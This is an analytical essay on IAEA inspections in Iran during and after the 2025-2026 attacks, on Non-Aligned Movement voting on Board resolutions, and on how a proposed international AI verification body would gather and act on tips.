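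The inspectors stayed in Iran during the war, the IAEA said on 24 June, but could not do their work. At the end of the month, the agency decided to withdraw them for their safety. Iran's parliament had voted on 25 June to suspend cooperation, and the president signed the law on 2 July. Iran cited its security and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026). Grossi answered that a domestic law did not change Iran's obligations under the NPT, UN News (2025) reported.

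On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an arrangement in Cairo for restarting inspections. It covered all declared facilities, including the bombed ones, and set out how the agency would notify Iran of inspections and how Iran would provide access. Iran would follow its own new internal procedures, but the two sides' legal rights and duties stayed the same, as Grossi explained in World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*.

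Grossi told the Board that November that inspectors had returned to many of the facilities the attacks had missed (IAEA, 2025), but they did not get into the damaged ones. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that the agency found Iran had taken no steps to implement the Cairo arrangement. On 20 November the Board passed another resolution demanding information and access, and Iran responded the same day by formally ending the arrangement.

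Much of what followed appears in Grossi's confidential report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) published in Persian translation. In January 2026 the agency warned Iran that without reports and access it could not conclude that no declared material had gone missing. Iran replied on 2 February that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections legally unenforceable and practically impossible. Later that month Grossi joined indirect talks between Iran and the United States in Geneva and advised on verification.

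The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, killing Ayatollah Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, and the agency once more stopped its inspections. On 17 June, President Donald Trump and Iran's president signed a memorandum providing for a final agreement that would deal with the enriched uranium, partly by diluting it inside Iran under the agency's supervision. Trump declared the memorandum dead three weeks later. In September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council.

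By November 2026 the agency had access to very little:

| Site or material | What the agency could do or see |
|---|---|
| Bushehr nuclear power plant | Inspected in September and October 2026 |
| Tehran research reactor and a nearby laboratory | Announced inspections repeatedly, but Iran did not let it in |
| Bombed enrichment plants | No access since June 2025 |
| Tunnels at Isfahan | Saw regular traffic near the entrance in commercial satellite images from early 2026 |
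| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Has never visited it and does not know exactly where it is |
| About 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent | Last verified a few days before the June 2025 war |

The agency is supposed to check such highly enriched uranium every month, so by mid-November it had missed about 17 checks. It told members that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material, and it called the lack of information "a matter of serious proliferation concern", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency did not find that Iran had diverted the uranium, some of which may be under rubble.

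Iranian officials tend to combine three accusations against the agency. They say that Grossi and his inspectors gave Iran's secrets to Israel, that the agency's reports served as a pretext for war, and that further inspections would supply targets for another attack. The evidence for each accusation is very different.

### Did inspectors pass secrets to Israel?

In early June 2025 Iran announced that its agents had obtained thousands of secret Israeli documents. On 12 June, the day of the Board's finding, Iranian media published the first of them. Tasnim, a news agency linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, said they showed that Grossi had "fully implemented" Israel's orders, according to Iran International's *Iranian media says alleged document trove points to Israel-IAEA collusion* (2025). Another agency, Fars, cited sources who alleged that Iran's classified letters to the IAEA had been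 secretly passed to Israel, according to Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*.

The published documents do not show this. The most prominent is a letter dated 2016 in which Merav Zafary-Odiz, then Israel's ambassador to the IAEA, asks Grossi for a meeting. Grossi did not work for the agency at the time and became its director general only in December 2019. According to JNS's *Iranian outlet publishes first batch of documents allegedly stolen from Israel*, he was then an Argentine diplomat and chaired the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear export controls, and Zafary-Odiz wrote to him in that role.

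Another document concerned a panel discussion at an American university. The Iranian outlet that published it claimed that a correspondent called "Ali" represented the IAEA, but offered no proof. The Jerusalem Post described the rest as public records of Grossi's visits to Israel and routine letters between him and the ambassador. These are Israeli and pro-Israel publications with an obvious interest in playing down the documents. But Iran chose what to publish, and if it had found one of its own confidential letters in an Israeli file, it would presumably have led with that.

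Grossi said that the Israeli material seemed to concern the Soreq research centre, the one facility his inspectors visit in Israel. If he was right, the case shows that information about an inspected site can reach an enemy, although here Iran obtained information about an Israeli site.

The agency, in turn, said in its report of 31 May 2025 that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed confidential agency documents some years earlier, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025). A state that knows what inspectors know can prepare its answers, and perhaps its sites. The theft does not excuse a leak to Israel, if there was one, but it shows that determined governments can get at the agency's files. This makes Iran's suspicion more plausible than Iran's own documents do.

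Iranian officials have since repeated the charge without adding much. In November 2026 Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that Grossi was passing information to Iran's enemies and had become "an element" of them, according to Anadolu's *İran*. The Western governments on the Board disagree. The UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement with the United States, France and Germany, praises the agency's work as independent and impartial. Neither statement proves anything, since Grossi's reports had helped one side and hurt the other.

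The IAEA's rules are closer to UNMOVIC's than to UNSCOM's. Its staff may not take instructions from governments or disclose confidential information. A state can also reject individual inspectors, as Iran has done. But the agency also uses experts paid for by governments, and its rules, like UNMOVIC's, would not have been enough to detect a hidden antenna. The charge that inspectors passed Iran's secrets to Israel could be true, but it is so far unsupported. In the Iraq case, American officials confirmed the story to journalists within days.

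### Were the reports a pretext for war?

This accusation rests mostly on dates. Israel attacked less than 24 hours after the Board's finding of 12 June 2025, as the Kurdish broadcaster Rudaw noted. The IAEA dated its next report before the second war 27 February 2026, and the war began the following day. Iran, China and Russia made a joint statement to the Board in November 2026. Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*, which is based on Iranian media, says that "unfounded warnings" from the agency came before each attack and that the attackers used them as justification. Esmail Baghaei, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, had put it more strongly in September, saying that Grossi had made the agency a link in a chain "connecting technical reporting with war", according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti.

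Tariq Rauf, who has criticised how the IAEA uses intelligence, rejects this. He told Gevorgyan that observers see an attack soon after a report and assume the report was the basis for it, an interpretation he called "not at all accurate". He got the dates of both attacks slightly wrong, and the correct dates make the gap in 2026 even shorter. This hardly weakens his argument, because a war of that size takes longer to plan. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that in November 2024, more than six months before the Board's finding, he had ordered preparations for the first attack.

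The two attacks came 13 days and one day after agency reports on Iran. The agency issues these reports about four times a year, before the Board's regular meetings. If attacks fell on random days, the chance of one landing within 13 days after a report would be 52 in 365, or about 14 percent, and the chance of both doing so would be about 2 percent. Pure coincidence is therefore fairly unlikely, but two attacks are very few, and choosing the 13-day window after seeing the dates makes the pattern look stronger than it is.

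The timing could have explanations other than collusion or coincidence. Trouble with Iran leads to both critical reports and plans for attack, and in February 2026 the failure of the Geneva talks could have determined when the attack came. The attackers may also have waited for a report or a Board vote because it gave them better diplomatic cover. If so, Iran is right that the attackers used the agency's work as a pretext, and they are responsible for doing so. The timing does not suggest that Grossi knew of the plans or wrote his reports to suit them.

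The attackers used the agency's numbers. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a nuclear explosion, as roughly enough for one bomb. Iran's 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs. When Netanyahu announced the attack in June 2025, he said Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine. The same calculation gives nine for the slightly smaller stockpile in the agency's May report. The agency could hardly have withheld the size of the stockpile from its members, since measuring it is one of the main purposes of inspections.

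The same May report had found no credible indications of a continuing weapons programme. A few days into the war, Grossi told CNN that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. Baghaei answered that this came too late. He had a point about emphasis, because governments and newspapers paid far more attention to the stockpile and the old undeclared sites. Saying that Grossi concealed the conclusion is less fair, because it was in his report two weeks before the attack.

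Iran also objects that Grossi did not condemn the bombing. In June 2025 Eslami sent him a letter, which the IAEA published, demanding that he end his "inaction" and threatening legal measures. Grossi has told the Board several times that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the UN Charter, international law and the agency's Statute. In the November 2026 report he acknowledged that the attacks had created an "unprecedented situation". Baghaei said Grossi had still failed to name "military aggression" as the main cause. The complaint about wording may be reasonable, but what Grossi said after an attack is not evidence that his earlier reports were false or that he wanted a war.

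### Would new inspections help the next attack?

According to ABNA24's *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, an Iranian account, Iran says that the United States has access to what inspectors learn and that nobody can guarantee it will not use this information to find new targets. This argument does not require any inspector to be corrupt or any report to be biased.

The first half of this is largely true, because the information reaches Washington openly. The standard safeguards agreement forbids the agency to pass what it learns to governments, but lets it give the Board specific information about how the agreement is working, as far as the Board needs it. The United States sits on the Board. In November 2025 the Board asked Grossi to report in detail on Iran's uranium, including its location, quantity and chemical form, and on Iran's centrifuges. Those reports go to all member states, including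 Israel. They are supposed to be confidential, but Reuters and the Associated Press both saw the November 2026 report on the day it came out.

Some of the information inspectors would gather in Iran would be useful to an air force. After the June 2025 strikes, the United States and Israel did not know for certain how much of the uranium enriched to 60 percent had survived or whether Iran had moved it. An inspector would have to find out both to verify the stockpile. The inspector would also see how badly the bombs had damaged each plant and perhaps which tunnels were usable, which a military planner would want to know before deciding whether to strike again.

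The United States has also sought such information, recently offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Iran raised the offer in a letter to the agency that autumn and said that nobody must disclose, misuse or exploit its data. In another account of the correspondence, Tabnak reported that Iran described information about its facilities, material and nuclear staff as vital to national security. Its concern about staff is understandable, since Israel killed several nuclear scientists in June 2025.

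A smaller dispute concerned careless remarks by Grossi. During the war in March 2026, he said in Washington that the new Isfahan enrichment plant was underground and that inspectors had not yet visited it. Iran's mission in Vienna called his comments on where its nuclear material and facilities were "deeply troubling", according to Iran International's *Iran mission to Vienna rebukes IAEA chief over nuclear disclosure remarks*. The remark probably told the attackers little, since the United States had attacked Isfahan the previous June, and months later the agency still did not know the plant's exact location. Even so, the head of an inspectorate would be wise not to discuss the location of a nuclear plant in the capital of a country that is bombing the plant's owner.

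There is no evidence that inspection data guided the attacks so far. The main targets had been public knowledge for years. Iran declared the new Isfahan plant one day before the bombing, but Israel's plans already existed by then, and the tunnels where diplomats think the plant is had long been an obvious target. The danger Iran describes comes mainly from what inspectors would find now, when the attackers' knowledge is out of date.

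The argument is also weaker for some sites than for others. The Tehran research reactor has been in the same place since the 1960s and inspectors visited it for decades, so an attacker would learn little from another visit, but Iran refused that too. Iran did allow every scheduled inspection at Bushehr in 2026, which Iran, China and Russia cited as proof of good faith. Those inspections also show that Iran can receive inspectors safely despite American threats when it wants to. Iran could reply that Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel, contains nothing secret and is an unlikely target.

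Secrecy about the uranium may have another use for Iran. If other governments don't know where the material is, they cannot be sure of destroying it in an attack, and they must consider that Iran could build a bomb from it. A government would refuse inspectors whether it feared bombing or wanted to keep the option of a weapon, so the refusal alone is weak evidence of Iran's motive.

Grossi told the Security Council on 27 October 2026 that the agency would take account of Iran's legitimate concerns about safety and security, and that a fresh look at the Cairo arrangement could help. He also asked Iran to begin with reports on the facilities undamaged by the attacks, and to let inspectors check them. This would be a sensible start because it would restore some verification while revealing little about the bombed sites, though it would leave the enriched uranium, which worries other governments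 most, until later.

Iran told the agency in November that it was firmly committed to resuming full inspections once legal and practical conditions allowed. Its ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, had told the Board a year earlier that the attacks had caused the present situation (*Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, 2025). At the November 2026 Board he said that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). In their joint statement, Iran, China and Russia made full inspections conditional on an end to the attacks and threats, and on credible assurances that neither would recur.

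The agency could meet part of the concern by telling the Board how much uranium its inspectors had verified without saying where it was, though the Board would first have to drop its request for the location. Only the United States and Israel could give the assurances that Iran wants, and on 3 November Iran was still complaining to the agency that Trump was publicly threatening to bomb its nuclear facilities again.

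## How Non-Aligned states vote

Very few NAM members vote against the resolutions on Iran that Western governments bring to the IAEA Board of Governors. Some vote in favour, and many abstain. Their votes suggest that the NAM does not fully agree with Iranian officials, who often describe their quarrel with the IAEA as the developing world's.

### Thirteen votes

The Board prefers to decide by consensus. Rediff reported that before September 2005 it had voted only twice in two decades, both times on reporting North Korea to the Security Council. The Board has voted on most of its Iran resolutions since then. The last column of the table counts only full members of the NAM, not observers such as Brazil.

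| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstained | NAM members (for, against, abstained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2005 | Found Iran in non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 | 5, 1, 8 |
| Feb 2006 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 | 8, 3, 5 |
| Nov 2009 | Criticised a hidden enrichment plant | 25 | 3 | 6 | 6, 3, 4 |
| June 2011 | Found Syria in non-compliance and reported it | 17 | 6 | 11 | 4 against |
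| Nov 2011 | Expressed concern about possible weapons work in Iran | 32 | 2 | 1 | 11, 2, 1 |
| June 2022 | Asked Iran to explain uranium traces | 30 | 2 | 3 | 10, 0, 3 |
| Nov 2022 | Called Iran's cooperation "essential and urgent" | 26 | 2 | 5 | None against |
| June 2024 | Repeated the demand | 20 | 2 | 12 | None against |
| Nov 2024 | Ordered a full assessment of Iran | 19 | 3 | 12 | 1 against |
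| June 2025 | Found Iran in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 | 3, 1, 9 |
| Nov 2025 | Demanded information and access | 19 | 3 | 12 | 1 against |
| June 2026 | Told Iran to account for its uranium | 21 | 3 | 10 | 1 against |
| Sept 2026 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | 1 against |

Iran Watch's *IAEA* (2005) and *IAEA* (2006) list how every country voted in the first two cases. But some NAM splits are incomplete because the Board meets in private, and diplomats often give reporters the totals and the names of the opponents without saying who abstained.

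Some rows add up to less than 35 because a country was absent or had lost its vote. A member loses its vote when it owes the agency two years' contributions. Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026) reports that one country could not vote in June 2026 because of unpaid dues. Reuters' *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks, diplomats say* (2026) identifies it as Venezuela, which had cast the only vote for Iran's side in September 2005.

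In the six Iran votes for which a full breakdown is available, NAM members voted in favour 43 times, abstained 30 times and voted against 10 times. Cuba and Venezuela cast six of the ten votes against. The count probably overstates the Movement's support for the resolutions, because five of the six missing Iran votes date from 2024 or later, when abstentions were more common. Even so, there is little sign of a bloc that regards the case against Iran as illegitimate.

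### Changed minds or changed members?

Some of the Board's seats change hands every September, so results may differ between votes because the members have changed. After the September 2005 vote, ten countries left and ten joined. Iran expected the new members to be friendlier overall, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Iran feels the heat*.

The ten new members were slightly less supportive than the ten they replaced. The departing members had cast five votes in favour and abstained five times in September 2005, while their replacements cast five votes in favour and two against, with three abstentions, in February 2006. The change of members therefore didn't affect the number of votes in favour. The rise from 22 to 27 came entirely from five countries that had abstained in September and stayed on the Board: Brazil, China, Russia, Sri Lanka and Yemen. Of these, Sri Lanka and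 Yemen were NAM members.

The same Board held the last three votes in the table. The sponsors won 19 votes in November 2025, 21 in June and 23 in September 2026, while Russia, China and Niger voted against each time. So about four governments must have moved from abstaining to voting in favour within ten months. Nobody has published the abstainers' names, so it is unclear how many of the four belong to the NAM.

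### The referral of September 2026

On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. It had found Iran in non-compliance fifteen months earlier, but needed a second resolution to report the breach to the Council, as Murphy explained in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

The four Western sponsors argued that the Board had no choice, because its Statute requires it to report non-compliance. In the UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), they listed five meetings at which the Board had delayed reporting to give Iran more time. They said Iran had given inspectors no access to any nuclear facility in the latest reporting period. This helps explain why some abstainers may have lost patience.

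The sponsors are right about the Statute, but after five postponements it is difficult to present the sixth decision as automatic. The Board evidently used timing as a bargaining tool, as it did in 2005. The delay again favoured Iran, but a government that suspects the Board of acting politically could still cite the delay as evidence.

The resolution imposed no sanctions and called for talks without preconditions. Russia and China can veto new penalties in the Security Council. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called the move "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

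Iran's first vice-president, Mohammad Reza Aref, called the resolution "the epitome of double standards", Rudaw reported. Two NAM members, Chile and Peru, had cosponsored it, and a third, Niger, opposed it. Burkina Faso voted against the resolutions of November 2024 and June 2025. The military governments of Niger and Burkina Faso have both grown close to Russia, and those ties may have influenced their votes as much as any view about inspections.

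Members of the Movement have also split in the Security Council. In September 2025, Britain, France and Germany were bringing back the UN sanctions on Iran that the 2015 nuclear deal had lifted, and the Council voted on a proposal to extend the sanctions relief. Algeria and Pakistan supported it, Panama, Sierra Leone and Somalia opposed it, and Guyana abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*.

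A year later, eight days after the referral, Pakistan abstained in a Council vote on an Iran sanctions panel. Geo News' *Pakistan abstains from UNSC vote on Iran sanctions panel* (2026) reports that its ambassador nonetheless backed the IAEA's role in resolving the issue and urged a return to negotiations. A government can evidently support the inspectors without supporting penalties based on their work.

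### Why the statements are warmer than the votes

Supporting a joint statement carries little political risk for most NAM members. They do not sit on the Board, and objecting to the text would mean arguing with a friendly government over non-binding wording. Board votes, however, are recorded by country, and both Washington and Tehran check how each government voted.

The statements are also less favourable to Iran than they may sound. In September 2003 the Non-Aligned Movement complained that a Western draft resolution demanded "unrestricted access", a term that even the Additional Protocol does not use. It did not criticise the inspectors, and in the same statement it expressed full confidence in the director general's impartiality.

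By 2010 the Movement was less deferential. It criticised the Secretariat itself over Amano's first Iran report, which had raised the possibility of current as well as past work on a warhead. Yet in November 2011, 11 of the 14 Non-Aligned members on the Board voted for the resolution that followed Amano's much harsher annex. Cuba and Ecuador voted against it and Indonesia abstained.

Iran has also failed to get some of its wording into NAM texts. Its draft for the 2008 ministerial meeting in Tehran said that sanctions were political and should end promptly, and that the Security Council had no legal basis for taking up the case. The Taipei Times reported that the later version omitted this passage and the one about Iran's fuel cycle. The story comes from American officials, but it fits the voting record.

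The statements most supportive of Iran come from much smaller groups, which readers could easily mistake for the Movement. The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024) reproduces one from June 2024, signed by Iran, Russia, China, Belarus, Nicaragua, Syria, Venezuela and Zimbabwe. Russia and China are not NAM members, which leaves six signatories, about 5 percent of the Movement. Iran had eight partners for a statement that November, according to Arms Control Association's *Iran Activates Centrifuges After IAEA Rebuke*, and seven a year later. Press TV's *Russia, China join Iran in dismissing IAEA draft resolution* (2026) reported that Iran issued a joint statement with only Russia and China before the referral in 2026.

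### Principle, solidarity, bargaining or pressure

Tanya Ogilvie-White's article *International Responses to Iranian Nuclear Defiance* (2007) examines why the Movement affirmed Iran's right to nuclear energy while some of its members voted to find Iran in non-compliance. Potter and Mukhatzhanova later subtitled their book on the Movement's nuclear politics *Principles vs. Pragmatism*. Several explanations fit part of the record.

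Solidarity is the explanation that least fits the voting record of Non-Aligned Movement (NAM) states. Governments that wanted to protect a fellow member would vote against the resolutions, but only about one in eight NAM votes has been against.

A government may believe both that the IAEA is harder on Iran than on America's friends and that Iran hid nuclear material. Such a government could sign a NAM statement about double standards, sincerely want equal treatment, and still vote against Iran without contradicting itself. An abstention could also reflect both beliefs.

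If distrust of foreign intelligence strongly guided votes, resolutions that relied on it should receive less support than others. The two votes of 2011 are a useful test because both followed reports that drew heavily on intelligence from governments. The resolution on Syria received only 17 votes in favour, while the one on Iran received 32 five months later. The Syrian resolution found the country in breach and referred it to the Security Council, while the Iranian one only expressed concern. The other obvious difference is that Russia and China opposed the first and supported the second.

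The other votes suggest that a resolution's consequences matter a good deal. In June 2022, 10 of the 13 NAM members on the Board supported a text that only asked Iran to cooperate, even though Russia and China voted against it. India, Libya and Pakistan abstained. Three years later, only 3 of the 13 NAM members that voted (Colombia, Ecuador and Morocco) supported a finding of non-compliance, close to the 5 of 14 that had supported one in 2005. The February 2006 vote fits this pattern less well, since half the NAM members on the Board voted to report Iran, but Russia and China were in favour that time.

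India is the best-known case of pressure on a Non-Aligned state's vote. In July 2005 it announced a civil nuclear deal with the United States that needed congressional approval, and that September it voted against Iran. Arms Control Wonk (2005), a blog on nuclear policy, called the vote notable because the United States had pressed India so hard. Before the February 2006 vote, the American ambassador said publicly that the deal would die in Congress unless India voted against Iran again, and India did.

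The deal cannot fully explain India's votes against Iran, because it was complete by the end of 2008 and India voted against Iran again in 2009 and 2011. India had its own reasons to dislike another nuclear programme in the region, particularly one supplied by Pakistan's A. Q. Khan. It abstained in June 2022 and June 2025.

India's January 2026 vote in another body, the UN Human Rights Council, gives some idea of how it weighs these things now. It voted against a resolution on Iran's violent suppression of protests. Nirupama Rao, a former Indian foreign secretary, said in The Telegraph India's *India stands with Iran* that India was partly wary of legitimising tools that others could later use against it over Kashmir. India was also seeking an American sanctions waiver for an Iranian port at the time, according to The New Indian Express' *India votes against UNHRC resolution condemning Iran’s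 protest crackdown* (2026), so it was willing to annoy Western governments while it needed something from Washington. The vote is weaker evidence of independence than it might be, because the United States does not sit on the council.

Iran also lobbies for votes. Just before the November 2024 vote, its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, telephoned his counterparts in Algeria, Bangladesh, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Pakistan and South Africa, Iran International reported. In the vote on the non-compliance finding seven months later, Burkina Faso voted against it and the other five abstained. The calls may have helped, though Araghchi presumably chose governments that were already sympathetic. For a country that trades with the West and buys or once bought Iranian oil, abstaining is a reasonable way to avoid seriously offending either side.

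Taken together, the votes look more like bargaining than like applying a theory about intelligence. Even so, many governments seem sincere when they complain of unequal treatment. The complaint appears to affect how far they will go in punishing Iran more than whether they accept the inspectors' findings.

### What abstentions cost

Under the Board's rules, a resolution passes if it gets more votes for than against, and abstentions do not count. The abstainers could not have changed the result of any of the twelve Iran votes by voting no. But if all eleven abstainers in the Syrian vote had opposed the resolution, it would have failed on a tie of 17 to 17.

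Even a completely united NAM would have struggled to defeat the findings against Iran. If every NAM member that voted in September 2005 had voted no, along with Russia and China, and the other abstainers had still abstained, the finding would have passed by 17 votes to 16. On the same assumption, the June 2025 finding would have passed by 16 to 15. This gives some support to the Iranian Foreign Ministry's (2025) complaint that the sponsors exploited their numerical dominance, since they had a narrow majority without any NAM votes. That majority also makes abstaining easy, because a government can usually assume the resolution will pass without its support.

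Abstaining has a political drawback, because both sides claim the abstentions as support. After the 2005 vote, an American official said that countries Iran had relied on, such as Russia, China and South Africa, had abstained, and that only Venezuela had voted with Iran (Scoop, *US Welcomes Atomic Energy Agency Vote on Iran*, 2005). Iran's Foreign Ministry, however, said in its *Statement by the Iranian Ministry of Foreign Affairs on IAEA Resolution* (2005) that the split showed there was no international consensus.

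bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) reported that Iran's spokesman Esmail Baghaei repeated this argument in 2026, noting that roughly a third of the Board had opposed the referral or withheld support. The figure is about right, but eight of those eleven countries had not sided with Iran either.

An abstention is also hard for the inspectors to interpret. A government may abstain because it doubts the evidence, because it fears that a resolution will lead to war, or because it wants good relations with everyone. The Secretariat could ease doubts about the evidence by showing more of it, but it can do very little about the other two reasons.

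There is little sign that abstentions have made Iran less cooperative. In November 2022, when only five countries abstained, Iran retaliated by enriching uranium to 60 percent at its underground plant at Fordow. It did so again in November 2024, when twelve abstained, by ordering the start of many advanced centrifuges, according to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program* (2024).

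The positions of Russia and China have mattered more than NAM votes. Both voted to report Iran in February 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions that December. In September 2026 they voted against, and they could have vetoed any Security Council action however NAM states voted in Vienna.

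## Where tips to an AI verification body would come from

No international body yet checks limits on AI development, so published designs are the only evidence of how one would handle tips. Scientific advisers wrote in the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) that a trusted verification system could be one of the most important ways to reduce the risks of advanced AI.

The most detailed design is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, California. The group considers superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task) a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform.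 By its figures, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took three times that many. The treaty would also ban some research and require monitoring of every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip for AI.

### What a tip would look like

| What the body checks | What a tip might be | How inspectors could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Satellite images of cooling towers, or unusual electricity use | Visit the building |
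| Chip stocks | Customs or sales records showing more chips than a country declared | Count the chips and check serial numbers |
| Training runs | An insider's account or an intercepted message | Examine code, logs and power records, or rerun part of the work |
| Banned research | A researcher's report, copied files or payments for rented chips | Interview staff, search computers and review code |

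A tip about a very large data centre would be much like a tip about a hidden reactor. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably find a data centre that draws ten megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because it needs cooling towers, which few buildings of its size have. At one megawatt, the cooling equipment looks like a hotel's or a hospital's, and a hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container. The ten-megawatt figure comes from one open study, so intelligence agencies may do better.

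Small sites matter because a violator could train on fewer chips for longer. At half their rated speed, 10,000 H100s would reach the draft treaty's training limit in a little over two days. A thousand would take about 23 days, and the hundred in the container about eight months. The 16 that a country does not have to declare would take four years.

New chips are easier to track than secret data centres are to find. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips through the supply chain rather than relying on finding the data centres. The body would then need fewer tips, though its records would come from a few manufacturers, mostly in the United States or places friendly to it. Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI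 chips may be unaccounted for, enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000.

AI research leaves the least visible evidence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026), a later paper by one of the treaty's drafters, cites an estimate that about half the innovations behind two prominent models took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to find secret projects.

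Governments can collect much of this evidence without the suspect's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists satellite images, insiders, electricity use, customs data and financial records as sources, and suggests ways to evade each. A violator could put the data centre underground or inside a power station, pay through shell companies, use older chips and employ few people. The paper also notes that data about a foreign electricity grid might come from espionage. China and Iran declared evidence from espionage unacceptable when they signed the nuclear test-ban treaty.

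### Who would see a tip, and who would act on it

The draft treaty would give the United States and China most of the power. They would initially be the only members of its Executive Council, which could admit others. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the checks but have no intelligence service of its own. Scher and colleagues consider one unnecessary because governments already have strong reasons to watch each other. The technical body would get secret intelligence mainly from what members chose to share, as the IAEA does. It would also have countries' declarations and its own monitoring.

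A government with a suspicion could confront the accused state, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain. Alternatively, the technical body could combine intelligence from several members and send its analysis to the Council. The Council could then propose a surprise inspection without any government being named as the accuser.

The Council would have to approve the inspection by consensus. The accused state would then have 24 hours to open the site, and could object to individual inspectors.

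The draft gives the accused no clear right to see the intelligence. The Council must provide "appropriate information in its possession", but the text does not specify who would receive it or whether it would include the original tip. The technical body would have to give the United States and China everything it received, unfiltered, so they would see tips about themselves. Iran wanted similar access in the dispute over the laptop documents, but under the draft only the two most powerful members would have it.

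Individuals could also send tips. The draft offers them asylum and promises to protect their identities, but it is unclear how this promise fits with the technical body's duty to withhold nothing from Washington and Beijing. If an engineer reported a secret American project, the body might have to pass the report to the American government.

The other designs leave more of these questions open:

| Design | Who may send a tip | Who sees it | Can the accused answer? | Who decides |
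|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Member states and individuals | The technical body, and the United States and China in full | Yes, but with no clear right to the evidence | The Council, by consensus |
| Scher | Governments and whistleblowers | Unspecified | Unspecified, though a researcher's own country might oversee an interview | Perhaps an international judge for searches, otherwise unspecified |
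| Wasil and colleagues | Governments and insiders | The government that collects it, with any wider sharing left to later work | Left to later work | Left to later work |

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals. Six include satellites, five include protection for whistleblowers and four include human intelligence or interviews. Two have no method for finding hidden facilities. They count two that include signals intelligence, but three would be fairer because the draft treaty's definition of national technical means also covers it.

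Two of the eight, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), combine satellites with whistleblowers and human sources. Koopmanschap and Barten leave aside the questions that the charge of bias is mostly about: who would run the system, how it would settle disputes, and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

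### When the supplier is also a suspect

In the nuclear cases, the United States supplied tips about other countries' programmes, while the NPT allowed it to keep its own weapons. Under an AI agreement, it would probably be the best-informed supplier of tips, but it would also be one of the countries most able to cheat, because it hosts leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

No government is likely to inform on its own secret project. In the earlier calculation about rivals and partners, the supplier's reporting rate for itself would be zero, so the body could infer nothing from the absence of an American tip about an American project.

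The supplier could also gain commercially from a false tip. Under the draft treaty, if the technical body could not be sure what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off. A foreign competitor might therefore lose weeks of work because of an unfounded accusation, even if inspectors eventually cleared it.

China could fill some of the gap in American reporting, since it has strong intelligence services and a strong motive to expose American cheating. But the Council could not act on a Chinese tip about an American site without American consent, because the draft treaty does not exclude the accused from the Council's decision. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, excludes both the accuser and the accused.

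Either power could also use its veto to protect a partner. A country close to neither would be worse off, because both might want to watch it and neither would have much reason to block an inspection. Two suppliers might make the supply of tips less selective without changing how selectively they are pursued.

Company insiders could supply tips that no government controls. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers well-known whistleblowers from various industries. At least 90 percent were insiders, and between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation. At least two-thirds first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it, which is fairly quick for a fraud but might be too late for a training run that takes weeks.

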